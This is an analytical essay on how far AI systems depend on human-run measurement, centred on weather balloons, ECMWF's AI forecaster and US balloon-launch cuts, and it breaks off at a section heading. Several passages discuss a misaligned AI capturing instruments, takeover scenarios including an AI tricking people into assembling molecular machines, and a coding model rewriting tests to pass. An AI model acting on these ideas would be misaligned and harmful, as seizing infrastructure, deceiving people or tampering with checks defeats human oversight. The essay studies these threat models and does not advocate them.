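# AI Dependence on Human-Run Measurement as a Question of Safety and Power

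## What measuring systems do for AI, and who runs them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that forecast the weather, predict the shapes of proteins or steer machines rely on readings of the physical world, and people still run most of the instruments, laboratories and data links that supply those readings. Some writers on AI safety treat this dependence as a source of human power over AI, because people could stop supplying the readings. Others expect that a powerful AI with goals of its own would try to take over the instruments. The example of weather forecasting makes this disagreement easier to follow, because AI models already produce forecasts every day from data that thousands of people collect.

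### From a balloon to a forecast

Weather stations across the world release balloons around midnight and noon UTC each day. Each balloon carries a radiosonde, a disposable instrument package that weighs 60 to 80 grams. More than 800 stations take these soundings, according to *What is a radiosonde?* from the US National Weather Service, which runs 92 of them. The balloon climbs about 300 metres a minute and can pass 35 kilometres before it bursts. As it rises, the radiosonde transmits pressure, temperature, humidity and position every second to an antenna on the ground, and the balloon's drift gives the wind speed and direction. A computer converts the signals into meteorological values, selects the significant levels, codes them and sends them to users, while a more detailed record goes to a national archive. If the balloon bursts below about seven kilometres, staff can reject the flight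 and release another.

The coded readings then cross borders, as they have for decades, over the Global Telecommunication System. *WIS 2.0*, by Fucile, Tandy and colleagues, calls this system the backbone of real-time data exchange for the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency. A newer network, WIS2, is replacing it, and the old system is due to close by 2033. Eleven nations, including China, Saudi Arabia and the United States, jointly operate WIS2's global infrastructure. More than 60 countries share data through the network, according to WMO's *WIS2 Operational Newsletter*.

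One destination is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body. There the readings go through data assimilation, which merges scattered, irregular observations with a background forecast (*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, 2026). ECMWF's system takes in over 20 million observations in each 12-hour cycle (*GraphDOP*, 2024) and produces an "analysis", a gridded estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere. Both ECMWF's physics-based forecast model and its AI model, the AIFS, start from this analysis. The AIFS, which has run operationally since February 2025, learned to forecast from ERA5, an archive that blends more than 50 years of observations with physics (Pinnington, *Introduction to Direct Observation Prediction (AI-DOP)*, 2026). The forecasts go back to national weather services, which decide whether to warn the public.

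The chain runs from instrument through transmission, processing and archive to a model and finally to a decision, and no single body controls all of it. Processing deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the AIFS receives an analysis, a grid that a physics model helped to make, rather than the balloon's temperature reading itself. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes Google's newest weather model, warns that forecasts inherit any biases in the analysis. When ECMWF upgraded its assimilation system, the new analyses were more accurate, but the AIFS at first made markedly worse forecasts from them because they differed from the ones it had been trained on. Staff had to fine-tune the model before it could use the better data.

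Some newer systems drop this step and forecast straight from raw observations, though most current AI weather models still begin from an analysis, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out. Dropping the step removes the physics model from the chain, but the forecasts still depend on balloons, satellites and stations.

Measurement infrastructure means everything that turns events in the world into usable data: instruments, laboratories, communication links, archives and staff. The model and the decision depend on that data but are not part of the infrastructure. Networks of weather sensors qualify, and so do laboratories. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, learned from structures that scientists had already solved through years of experimental work, about 147,000 of them according to Times Higher Education's *Replaced by bots?*.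 Data pipelines qualify too, even without a physical instrument. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts system logs, databases and web scraping as "virtual" sensors. Its list of physical sensors includes people who describe to an AI what they see or hear, so a person can be an instrument as well as operate one.

Public bodies run most of the weather chain, but this reflects the history of weather measurement and need not be true of other measuring systems. Even in weather, the private company WindBorne owns both the long-duration balloons it flies and the AI forecasting system that uses their readings.

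### Informing, scoring and watching

A measurement can inform an AI, score it, or show people what it is doing.

The most familiar use of measuring systems is to supply AI with information. Fresh data from geostationary satellites lets Google's WeatherNext 3 issue a new forecast every hour, while traditional global models issue one every six hours.

AI systems are scored both in training and while they work. A developer training a coding model would like to reward it for functions that always behave as intended, but nobody can check every case, so the developer rewards functions that pass a set of tests. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes this example and that of a website that measures how long users spend on it instead of how satisfied they are, and in both cases the score is a stand-in for what people want.

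To illustrate how measurement can be used to watch an AI, Roger and colleagues had a language model write stories in which an AI receives a profit target and an auditor then checks whether the money is really there by consulting the bank's website, calling the bank and analysing the transactions. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) urged governments to build their own measurement and monitoring infrastructure, partly so that they would depend less on third parties for knowledge of what AI can do.

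The radiosonde serves all of these purposes. It informs the AIFS through the analysis. It also helps to score the AIFS, because the model is trained to match the ERA5 record, which draws on decades of balloon readings. People also use it to check forecasts after the fact. Ramos, Lemburg and colleagues (2026), for example, compared ECMWF's physics-based forecast model with radiosonde observations of atmospheric rivers, the bands of moist air that bring extreme rain to western Europe. The same comparison would work on an AI forecast. Microsoft's regional system, described in *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (2026), uses weather-station readings directly to score the model during training.

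If someone falsified weather balloon data, a forecast would start from the wrong state of the atmosphere, a model in training would learn the wrong patterns, and people checking forecasts would miss real faults. An AI that wanted to forecast well would have a strong reason to keep its starting data accurate. It would not necessarily have the same interest in the accuracy of the data used to score or audit it, so anyone who makes an argument about "the AI's need for measurement" has to specify which use they mean.

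### Dependence and leverage

One party's dependence on another is how much worse it would do if it had to replace what the other supplies with the best substitute. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, quantifies this in a game-theoretic model of humans and AI. If θ (theta) is the fraction of its full productivity that an AI keeps without human cooperation, its dependence on people is 1 − θ, which ranges from complete dependence at θ = 0 to none at θ = 1.

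Nobody has measured θ for an advanced AI, but weather researchers have measured something close to it for a narrow one. In a 2026 technical memorandum, Niels Bormann and colleagues at ECMWF reproduced the analyses for two three-month periods, leaving out one class of observation each time, and gave the results to both the physics-based model and the AIFS. Without data from balloons, weather stations, aircraft, ships and buoys, the AIFS's five-day forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere were about as good as its forecasts six hours further ahead had been with all the observations. The AI model's forecasts generally worsened more than the physics-based model's. For high-altitude winds in the tropics they worsened at least twice as much, though the AIFS remained the better forecaster overall.

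Six hours is a modest loss for such a drastic cut, because satellites filled most of the gap. But people run the satellites too, and the National Weather Service lists "ground truth for satellite data" among the uses of radiosondes, so the satellites rely on the instruments they replaced. The AIFS had also been trained on all the old balloon flights, so the experiment measured its dependence on current readings but not on past ones. However, retraining the model to cope with sparser data, which the researchers did not do, might have recovered part of the loss. In a very early version of ECMWF's experimental system that learns from observations alone, withholding selected readings did up to a hundred times as much damage as in the physics-based model, so how developers build an AI partly determines how much it depends on an instrument.

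Leverage is the ability to change another party's conduct by credibly threatening to withhold something it depends on. Dependence alone is not enough. If one balloon operator refuses to launch and others carry on, the forecaster loses little, and in Mohseni's model suppliers who compete to sell the same input gain no bargaining power however badly the AI needs it. A party's fallback is what it can still get if cooperation ends, and a good fallback weakens any threat. (Mohseni uses "leverage" more broadly, to include the losses people could impose on an AI if bargaining failed.) Leverage comes mostly from readings that inform an AI, and to some extent from those that score it. Readings used to watch an AI provide little, because a threat to stop watching would give it little reason to change its conduct.

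### Capture and takeover

Capture means gaining control of what a measuring system observes or reports, whether by force, fraud, purchase, persuasion or replacement. A buyer could capture a balloon network by acquiring the company that flies it. An intruder could capture it without touching the balloons, by altering the software that encodes the readings. Measurement tampering, a narrower term, means altering readings so that a result looks good when it is not. Capture need not involve tampering, since a captor may prefer accurate data, and a coding model that rewrites one test to force a pass has tampered but captured almost nothing.

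A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with what its developers or users intend. A takeover happens when AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not they kill anyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts abrupt takeover with a slower process in which AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and government until people have little influence over any of them. People can also take control of measuring instruments, and a government or company that did so would be dangerous even without a misaligned AI.

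### Readings compared with power, chips and repair

An AI that loses access to new readings can keep running, unlike one that loses electricity, but its information about the world becomes increasingly out of date. How much this matters depends on the task. A storm forecasting system has serious problems by the next day, while a system that proves theorems may never be affected. Old readings also remain available. ERA5 will still contain weather data for 1990 whatever happens to the balloon stations, whereas a data center needs a continuous supply of electricity. A model can also sometimes estimate a missing reading from other readings, but it can't replace a missing chip with an estimate.

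Operators of measuring systems who object to an AI's conduct can stop work, but they can also keep sending data and falsify it, an option with no real equivalent for a power company.

Writers nonetheless tend to argue about all these needs at once. In Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a list that included power lines, fiber optic cables, delivery trucks and failing servers. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, deliberately groups these needs in a January 2026 essay. She asks when AI systems could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died, a condition she calls self-sufficiency. Her answer covers power, mining, chip-making, repair and scientific discovery.

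There are good reasons to group measurement with other human labor. A ground antenna needs electricity and a technician, and a chip factory needs instruments to find faults in its wafers. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee, discusses the engineers in Taiwan who know which settings a particular machine requires, and it is hard to say whether that knowledge belongs to repair or to measurement. But the grouping can mislead, because an AI that would fail without electricians would not necessarily have to bargain with meteorologists.

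### Two rival claims

The leverage claim holds that an AI that needs human-run instruments must keep people willing to run them. Lee makes a similar argument about infrastructure in general. He argues that if everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, the internet would quickly stop working, and so would any superintelligent AI connected to it. The research group AI Impacts adds that before replacing those people, an AI would have to test its whole supply chain or else risk its future on skills it had never tried. Applied to measurement, the argument implies that an AI that mistreated the people who launch balloons or run laboratories would lose its knowledge of the world. This would restrain an AI only if the operators could stop, the AI expected that they would, and its other sources were clearly worse.

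The capture claim holds that an AI's need for measurements also gives it a reason to take control of the instruments, since other parties could otherwise cut off or falsify its readings. Mohseni cites the more general argument that more resources help with almost any open-ended goal. Dependable readings are one such resource. An AI could take the instruments without getting rid of their operators. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could hold robust control of the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Lee puts full self-sufficiency decades away but grants that an AI could in theory run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and do as they are told, though he doubts they would stand for it. Those people would provide the AI with readings as well as physical labor. For the capture claim to hold, control must be worth more to the AI than buying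 the data, and the instruments must keep working after the seizure.

Both claims assume that an advanced AI would need a large and continuing supply of new readings. If it could achieve most of its goals with archived data, both claims would be weak.

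## How much new measurement an advanced AI would need

An advanced AI could rely on archived data only if thinking could replace most experiments. Many people who doubt that AI will transform the world within months say it can't. However fast a system reasons, cells take hours or days to divide, and patients in a drug trial take months to get better or worse. Moderna made the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine about 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. US regulators authorized the vaccine almost ten months later, and trials in people took up most of that time. Designing the vaccine instantly would have shortened the whole effort by about 13%.

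Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would lead to human extinction, accept part of this. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the book's website, they compare research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only two and a half times faster.

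### The speed-up calculation

If measurement takes a fraction m of a research project's time and thinking becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (m + (1 − m)/k) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of measurement, making the thinking 1,000 times faster cuts it to about three days. The measurement still takes a year, so the whole project runs about 9.9 times faster.

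| Measurement at the start | Change to measurement | Speed-up if thinking is 1,000 times faster | Limit if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the project | none | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 10% of the project | halved | 19.6 times | 20 times |
| 50% of the project | none | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 50% of the project | halved | 4.0 times | 4 times |

Once thinking is this fast, making it faster gains almost nothing, while each of the first few halvings of measurement time nearly doubles the project's speed. To finish the ten-year project 100 times faster, the AI would have to cut a year of measurement to about 33 days. But the formula treats the amount of measurement as fixed, which Yudkowsky and Soares think is the mistake. They argue that a civilization of brilliant people running at 10,000 times human speed would notice that it spent nearly all its time waiting for results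 and would work on shortening the wait. They list six ways to do this.

### Getting by with fewer experiments

An AI could answer a question by reanalyzing old data. Yudkowsky and Soares mention AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation. The robots need few new trials because people have already measured how objects fall, slide and collide, and programmers have built those results into the simulator.

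Some physics takes too much computation to simulate exactly. In principle, the Schrödinger equation gives the behavior of the electrons in a salt crystal. But describing just 28 electrons on a grid with ten points in each direction takes 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Physicists therefore use approximations. One of the better ones takes about 10,000 times as long when the number of electrons rises tenfold. When van Schilfgaarde, Kotani and Faleev tested a version of it in 2006, it was about 8% off for a basic electrical property of diamond. An AI may well find better approximations, but nobody knows how much better they can get. For now, a laboratory can often measure such a property more accurately than a computer can predict it.

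Another option is a faster test that is just as reliable, but someone has to run the slow test at least once to find out whether the fast one can replace it. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed to be an early sign that the drugs would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tracked deaths and found more among patients taking the drugs than among those who weren't.

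An AI could also run many quick, unreliable tests in parallel. If their errors are independent, averaging 100 tests cuts the random error to a tenth of a single test's. Averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the tests share, such as one caused by a contaminated chemical from a single supplier. This method saves time by using more equipment, so an AI that relied on it would need more laboratories.

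The cleverest of the six is to combine tests and untangle the results later. If exactly one of 1,000 samples contains a poison, testing them separately takes up to 999 tests. A lab can instead number the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit. A sample goes into the third mixture, for example, only if its third digit is 1. The poisoned mixtures then show which digits of the bad sample's number are 1, so ten tests identify it, and all ten can run at once. Here a little reasoning does replace measurement. The scheme fails if several samples contain poison or if mixing weakens the signal, and messier problems need more tests.

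Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest building devices that run experiments faster, such as a bacterium that takes instructions by radio and makes whatever drug the AI wants to try. Nobody has built one. They cite the Human Genome Project, which people expected to take 15 years and $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This supports their claim that measurement can become much faster. But reaching that speed took most of the project's 13 years, and developing better instruments itself requires experiments.

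Finally, an AI could skip a test by building something that works whichever theory is true. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one corrected for Einstein's relativity and one not. In the usual account, though, a test satellite launched in 1977 carried one atomic clock with a correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They let the clock run uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it gained time almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicted, and switched on the correction. The design let them launch before everyone agreed on the theory, but they still took the measurement. This approach also becomes impractical as uncertainties multiply, since ten guesses about each of three parts make 1,000 combinations.

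Only reanalysis and designs of this last kind can remove the need for an experiment. The other approaches speed up experiments or reduce their number, so an AI using them would still need instruments.

### What Einstein already knew

General relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity, is Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of how much a good thinker can learn from old data. Astronomers first tested the theory on new data in May 1919, when they photographed stars near the eclipsed Sun to see whether the Sun's gravity bent the starlight. Yudkowsky and Soares say this test took eight years to come, and argue that the wait did not delay any real progress because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. They say scientists prefer new observations to old ones because new ones protect against hindsight and cheating, and that a better reasoner would not need this protection.

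Einstein completed his theory in November 1915, three and a half years before the 1919 eclipse. The wait was eight years only if counted from 1911, when he had a partial theory that predicted half the correct bending of starlight. A good eclipse photograph at that point would have contradicted that prediction.

Mercury is the stronger part of the example. The point where the planet comes closest to the Sun, its perihelion, moves a little with each orbit. The pull of the other planets accounts for more than 500 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but not for all of it. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier announced the discrepancy in 1859 after reanalyzing observations of Mercury crossing the face of the Sun, made between 1697 and 1848. Simon Newcomb, an astronomer in the United States, later refined the figures, and Einstein got them from a younger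 colleague, Erwin Freundlich. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, translate the paper in which Einstein used them. His formula for the extra movement in each orbit was

24π³a² / (T²c²(1 − e²)),

where a is half the long axis of the orbit, T the time the planet takes to go round, e a measure of how stretched the orbit is, and c the speed of light. Astronomers and physicists had already measured all four, so Einstein had nothing to adjust. The formula gives 43 arcseconds per century for Mercury, and the unexplained movement was 45, give or take 5. He wrote to a colleague that he now appreciated "the pedantic precision of astronomy that I secretly used to make fun of".

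Other people also supplied the rest of Einstein's evidence. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) notes that Loránd Eötvös showed that an object's weight and its resistance to being pushed match to about one part in a billion, which fits Einstein's idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley used an instrument on a stone slab floating in mercury to look for changes in the speed of light as the Earth moves through space, and found none. Einstein's theories needed few numbers, but other people had spent more than two centuries collecting them.

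Scientists could explain the data without relativity. Many physicists, including Michelson, went on believing in the ether, the substance that supposedly carried light, and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects shrink as they move through it by just enough to hide the effect, according to Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*. Astronomers explained Mercury's movement by an undiscovered planet, Vulcan. Einstein did not treat Mercury as decisive either. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated its movement from a draft of the theory and got 1,821 arcseconds, because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy and the formula squares its mass. The correct result for the draft was 18, less than half of what they needed, yet Einstein kept working on the draft for two more years. Janssen and Renn call this perfectly rational. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously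 known evidence* (2022) points to a separate calculation that satisfied Einstein that the draft could handle rotation. He realized in 1915 that it could not.

These two years support Yudkowsky and Soares's argument more than the eclipse does. Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had come close to the right equations in 1912–13 but rejected them because of a mistaken assumption. They needed better reasoning rather than new measurements, and a system that calculated quickly and reliably might have saved them most of that time.

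Present AI systems may not be able to come up with the assumptions that a new theory starts from. Zahavy argues that a language model could derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with them, because Newton's theory already fitted nearly all the data. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing this by training a model only on what people knew in 1911. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, describes some attempts at similar tests. The independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900 and gave it evidence that had puzzled physicists of the time. Its output once described light as breaking up into many separate pulses, which is close to the modern idea of photons, but mostly imitated the language of old physics books. A one-person project is weak evidence of what the strongest AI could do. Another model, built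 by a team and supposedly limited to knowledge from before 1930, could answer some questions about the 1950s, so later text had evidently leaked into its training data.

Gravity is also an unusually favorable case, since one short law covers everything from apples to planets. Even an AI with a complete set of physical laws would not know the details of particular objects. Two blocks of silicon obey the same equations but can behave differently because they contain different impurities. To find out which impurities a block contains, someone or something has to examine it.

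### Could an AI build molecular machines without trial and error?

People disagree most sharply about a scenario Yudkowsky has described for many years. An AI designs proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny factory. It emails DNA sequences to companies that make biological molecules to order, then pays or tricks someone into mixing the products in a beaker. This produces a crude machine that builds better machines, and eventually ones that could kill everyone. Because the AI has done the design work in advance, people have little time to notice failed attempts.

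The best argument that this could work is that the AI chooses what to build. It only has to find one design, among an enormous number, whose parts are predictable enough, rather than predict the behavior of every protein, and it can leave wide margins for error. Engineers can make a tap that works without predicting how turbulent water will swirl inside the pipe. The AI could also order many variants at once and let the successful ones carry on. Defenders of this argument add that people once doubted whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and AlphaFold now does it routinely.

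The best objection is that the information needed to identify the predictable designs may not exist. AlphaFold learned from a large archive of solved protein structures, but no such archive exists for protein machines that follow instructions and build things, because nobody has made them. Knowing a protein's folded shape also isn't enough to predict much of what it will do when it meets other molecules or when the acidity changes. Small uncertainties compound over many steps, so a 20-step plan in which each step has a 90% chance of working the first time has only a 12% chance of working overall. Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 73%, but if all ten rest on the same mistaken belief about chemistry, they will all fail.

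Progress in protein design suggests that AI greatly reduces trial and error but does not eliminate it. In June 2025, Chai Discovery reported designing antibodies for 52 targets and testing no more than 20 designs for each. For half of the targets, at least one design attached. Older methods often required screening thousands or millions of candidates. Building a factory is far harder than designing an antibody that attaches to its target, so the skeptics have the stronger argument that an AI would not succeed on the first try.

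An advanced AI might not need decades of new measurement. Skeptics often base estimates of decades on the history of aircraft, submarines or vaccines, but that work took so long partly because humans think slowly. If measurement made up a tenth of a 30-year program, an AI that thought 1,000 times faster could finish in about three years, and sooner if it found ways to test less. Those years would still matter, because each experiment would give people a chance to discover what the AI was doing.

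### Proofs, experiments and model collapse

An AI doing mathematics rarely has to wait for the physical world. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, check each step of a proof written in a formal language. An AI can write a proof, run the checker, correct its mistakes and try again thousands of times inside a data center. AI systems reached the silver-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024 and the gold-medal standard in 2025. In May 2026 AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, and it has since solved other famous problems. Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told reporters that the Erdős result was a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced small new abstractions as well as combining known ideas. This weakens the claim that AI can only rearrange existing human ideas.

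But a proof can only establish what follows from general relativity's equations, not that Mercury obeys them. Mullainathan and his colleagues also trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all followed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits, 张 reports, but it produced a different, wrong law for each system. A model can evidently have accurate data and still miss the rule behind it. It then needs either a better way of reasoning or new cases that expose the error.

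An AI short of new readings might try to produce its own training data. In July 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that training models on the output of earlier models can degrade them, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Rare words and unusual facts disappeared first, because each model produced fewer of them than it had seen. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors.

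Other researchers soon found that the result depends on throwing the original data away. When Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept the human-written text and added each generation's output to it, the models stopped getting steadily worse. In a simple mathematical version of the problem, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replaces old, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value if the data accumulates, because each new batch is a smaller share of the total. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues (2024) showed that filtering out bad examples, even imperfectly, can also prevent collapse.

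Model collapse is a poor argument that AI will always need people to supply fresh data. An AI that keeps its archives can avoid it, and in mathematics a proof checker is an excellent filter for generated data. But generated data can't provide a fact about the world that is neither in the archive nor implied by it. An experiment may be the only reliable filter for a claim about a new drug.

### Data that comes only from use

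Some of the data an AI lacks may come from customers and colleagues instead of laboratories. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that AI systems get good at what they can practice, and that outside coding they have little to practice on. Programmers have left a huge record of their work because the code they write is itself a record. For most other jobs, the internet contains advice and commentary but few step-by-step records of anyone doing the job. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. An AI that learned more from each example would still gain little if it had almost no examples.

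Reed also doubts that simulation can fill the gap. An AI practicing in a data center needs to know whether what works in simulation would work outside it. This is difficult even in coding. Reed cites evidence that maintainers of real software would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability. Some information does not exist in advance, because people reveal what they want only when they choose what to buy. Reed considers the reply that an AI could learn very quickly once it was out in the world, and answers that nobody could perfect such a learning method without testing it on a wide range of real problems.

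The essay includes a warning about its own "bombastic claims", and much of its evidence is anecdotal. Its argument is most convincing for work such as selling or negotiating, where success depends on how other people react, and less so for engineering, since a bridge's strength does not depend on anyone's preferences. Reed's conclusion is nonetheless close to the leverage claim: organizations holding data on real economic activity have far more power than they realize. He says Ukraine is already using that power. But AI companies already collect some of this data whenever people use their products, and those people may never think of themselves as supplying anything they could withhold.

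### Old readings, new readings and the people who make them

Any AI that acts in the physical world needs some measurements, but this alone gives people little power over it. Einstein needed Newcomb's figures to check his theory against Mercury's orbit, but Newcomb had died in 1909 and could not have withdrawn them. Similarly, an AI that already has a copy of an archive can use it without further help from the people who made the measurements.

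An AI needs new measurements when no archive contains the answer. A drug developer, for example, needs them for each new molecule. Better analysis can reduce the number needed, sometimes greatly, but a storm forecaster would still need some.

An AI that needs new measurements may not need people to make them. A satellite can keep taking readings for years after an engineer last touched it, and research groups are building laboratories in which AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. The leverage claim holds only where an AI needs people to get the new readings it requires, while the capture claim could hold even if robots operated every instrument.

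## What people still do to keep the instruments working

How much an AI depends on people for new readings varies with the instrument. Some sensors work unattended for years, while others stop the day their staff stay home. Weather balloons, a robotic biology laboratory and the atomic clocks behind official US time differ widely in how much they need staff. Events in 2025 and 2026 made it easier to see what the staff do in each case: job cuts for the balloons, a published experiment for the laboratory and a windstorm for the clocks.

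### How readings enter a forecast

The AIFS forecasting model starts from the analysis, ECMWF's gridded estimate of the atmosphere, and produces a grid for six hours later. It uses that grid as the input for the next step, and after 40 steps it has a ten-day forecast. A mistake in the first grid passes into all the later ones, where it usually grows and moves with the weather. When staff shortages forced some US stations to launch their balloons at unusual hours, Bridge Michigan reported that nearly all of those stations were west of Michigan, where much of the state's weather comes from. A gap in measurements over the Plains could become a large forecast error by the time a storm reached the Great Lakes.

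Readings also shape AI models through training. Most leading AI weather systems were trained on ERA5, the archive behind the AIFS, according to Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis*. A missed launch therefore gives the next forecast a poorer starting estimate and leaves a permanent gap in the archive that will train later models. The damage to the forecast is over in a week or two, and one flight is a minute share of the archive.

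*The Global Observing System* (Barrell, Riishojgaard and Dibbern, 2013) counted about 11,500 land stations, 1,300 balloon stations, 1,000 radars, 4,000 ships, 1,750 buoys and more than 3,000 aircraft in the network that supplies these readings. Some of these figures are now out of date. WMO's *Global Observing System (GOS)*, for example, gives about 1,000 balloon stations. Together with the satellites, the network delivers more than 100 million observations a day, according to WMO. WMO coordinates the network but owns almost none of the instruments.

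Some of these instruments need hardly any attention from meteorologists. Surveyors installed thousands of satellite-navigation receivers to measure positions, and meteorologists discovered that they could use delays in the signals to estimate the water vapor overhead. Airliners already carry temperature and wind sensors, and onboard software sends the readings to weather services. But these readings still depend on pilots and mechanics, who wouldn't describe their work as measuring the weather.

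Balloons take more deliberate effort. Without an automated launcher, someone has to fill each one with hydrogen or helium, attach the radiosonde and release it, whatever the weather. Everything between the release and the finished forecast can run automatically, unless the ground equipment breaks. About 15 ships, mostly in the North Atlantic, carry equipment that automates the launch too.

### Taking readings away from an AI

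The six-hour loss that Bormann and colleagues found was for the Northern Hemisphere, when they withheld readings from balloons, ground stations and other conventional instruments. In the Southern Hemisphere, which has more ocean and fewer ground instruments, ECMWF's researchers found that withholding the satellites' microwave readings caused the largest loss, also about six hours.

Six hours is a quarter of the improvement that forecasters traditionally made in a decade, but Google's newest AI model gained about that much on its predecessor in little more than a year, according to *WeatherNext 3*. The AIFS is about half a day ahead of ECMWF's physics-based model in the Northern Hemisphere at day five, so even without any conventional readings it forecast better than the older model did with all of them. Better software can therefore hide the loss of instruments. A government that judged its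 balloon network only by forecast accuracy could close the network, switch to a better model and see its forecasts improve.

In the experiment, removing the balloons and ground instruments also shifted the averages in the analyses. Average sea-level pressure fell by as much as 2 hectopascals at high latitudes, and parts of the lower tropical atmosphere came out more than 0.4°C colder than with the full system. No other loss shifted the averages near the ground as much. This suggests that the older instruments keep the satellite-based estimates steady, though two three-month trials can't show how far the estimates would drift over several years.

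Microsoft's regional forecaster also worked well with missing data. According to *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models*, its errors barely changed when researchers withheld data from a random 30% of weather stations, and its forecasts were only slightly worse when they withheld half. But this was a mild test, because the model kept its satellite and other inputs, and most stations removed at random still have working neighbors. A budget cut or a war can shut down all the stations in a region.

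### What happened when the balloon crews shrank

The US National Weather Service lost about 15% of its staff in 2025, when the Trump administration cut federal jobs. On March 7, the service suspended some weather balloon launches at Albany and at Gray, Maine, for lack of staff (Hopkins, *Intermittent Suspension of Radiosonde Observations at Albany, New York, and Gray, Maine*, 2025). Later that month it halted or reduced launches at 11 locations (Inside Climate News, *NOAA Cuts Weather Balloon Launches Due to Staff Shortages After DOGE Layoffs*). In April the office in Medford, Oregon, stopped its evening launches because it had too few people to launch safely (OPB, *Weather balloon launch suspensions could lead to less accurate forecasts from Medford*, 2025). Some offices, including Medford, were already short of staff before the cuts.

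In 2026 many National Weather Service offices launched their weather balloons late, and large parts of the central and western United States went without the standard morning flight for months, as the meteorologist Alan Gerard (2026) describes in *NWS resumes normal morning balloon releases at CONUS upper air sites*. Building and equipment problems also kept some sites from operating for long periods. An afternoon balloon still takes good readings, but forecasters can't combine them with that morning's readings to map the upper air across the country at one moment. At sites used for forecasting severe weather, crews missed the 7 a.m. launch on 25 of 30 days, according to Representative Sharice Davids's office.

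The most serious allegation concerns April 13, 2026, when tornadoes struck near Kansas City and injured three people. In a letter to the Weather Service, Representative Gabe Amo (2026) and 33 other members of Congress said that nobody had launched balloons upstream of eastern Kansas beforehand, and that the tornado watch came only 30 minutes before the first touchdown. Watches usually come hours ahead. The letter is partisan and doesn't establish that the missing balloons delayed the watch, since forecasters sometimes miss storms even with all the data. The Weather Service denied that its forecasts had suffered. Gerard calls the evidence on computer models mixed, but is sure that the gaps made forecasters less confident in their maps and models. None of this conflicts with ECMWF's modest six hours, because an average over several months and half the planet could easily hide a much larger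 effect on one afternoon in Kansas.

The morning launches resumed on November 1, 2026, several weeks after headquarters ordered every office to return to the international schedule. From that day, Gerard found soundings from almost the whole country outside Alaska, where long-standing problems continued. *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (CBS News, 2026) reported that by July the service had been hiring for hundreds of mostly entry-level jobs, so some offices may have had more people by November. But the change happened across the country on a single morning, which suggests that management had become part of the reason for the late launches. Nobody had withheld readings to win a concession, so the episode is evidence of dependence but provides little evidence about bargaining power.

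Forecasters had partial substitutes while the balloons were missing. CIMSS's *When upper air soundings are missing* recommends NUCAPS, which estimates temperature and moisture at different heights from satellite readings. Unlike a drifting balloon, it doesn't provide wind data. Aircraft can measure wind, but only where airlines fly. Many African countries struggle to launch even one or two balloons a day, and as of April 2026 six Kenya Airways planes were helping to fill the gap, according to WMO (2026).

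### A laboratory that an AI directs

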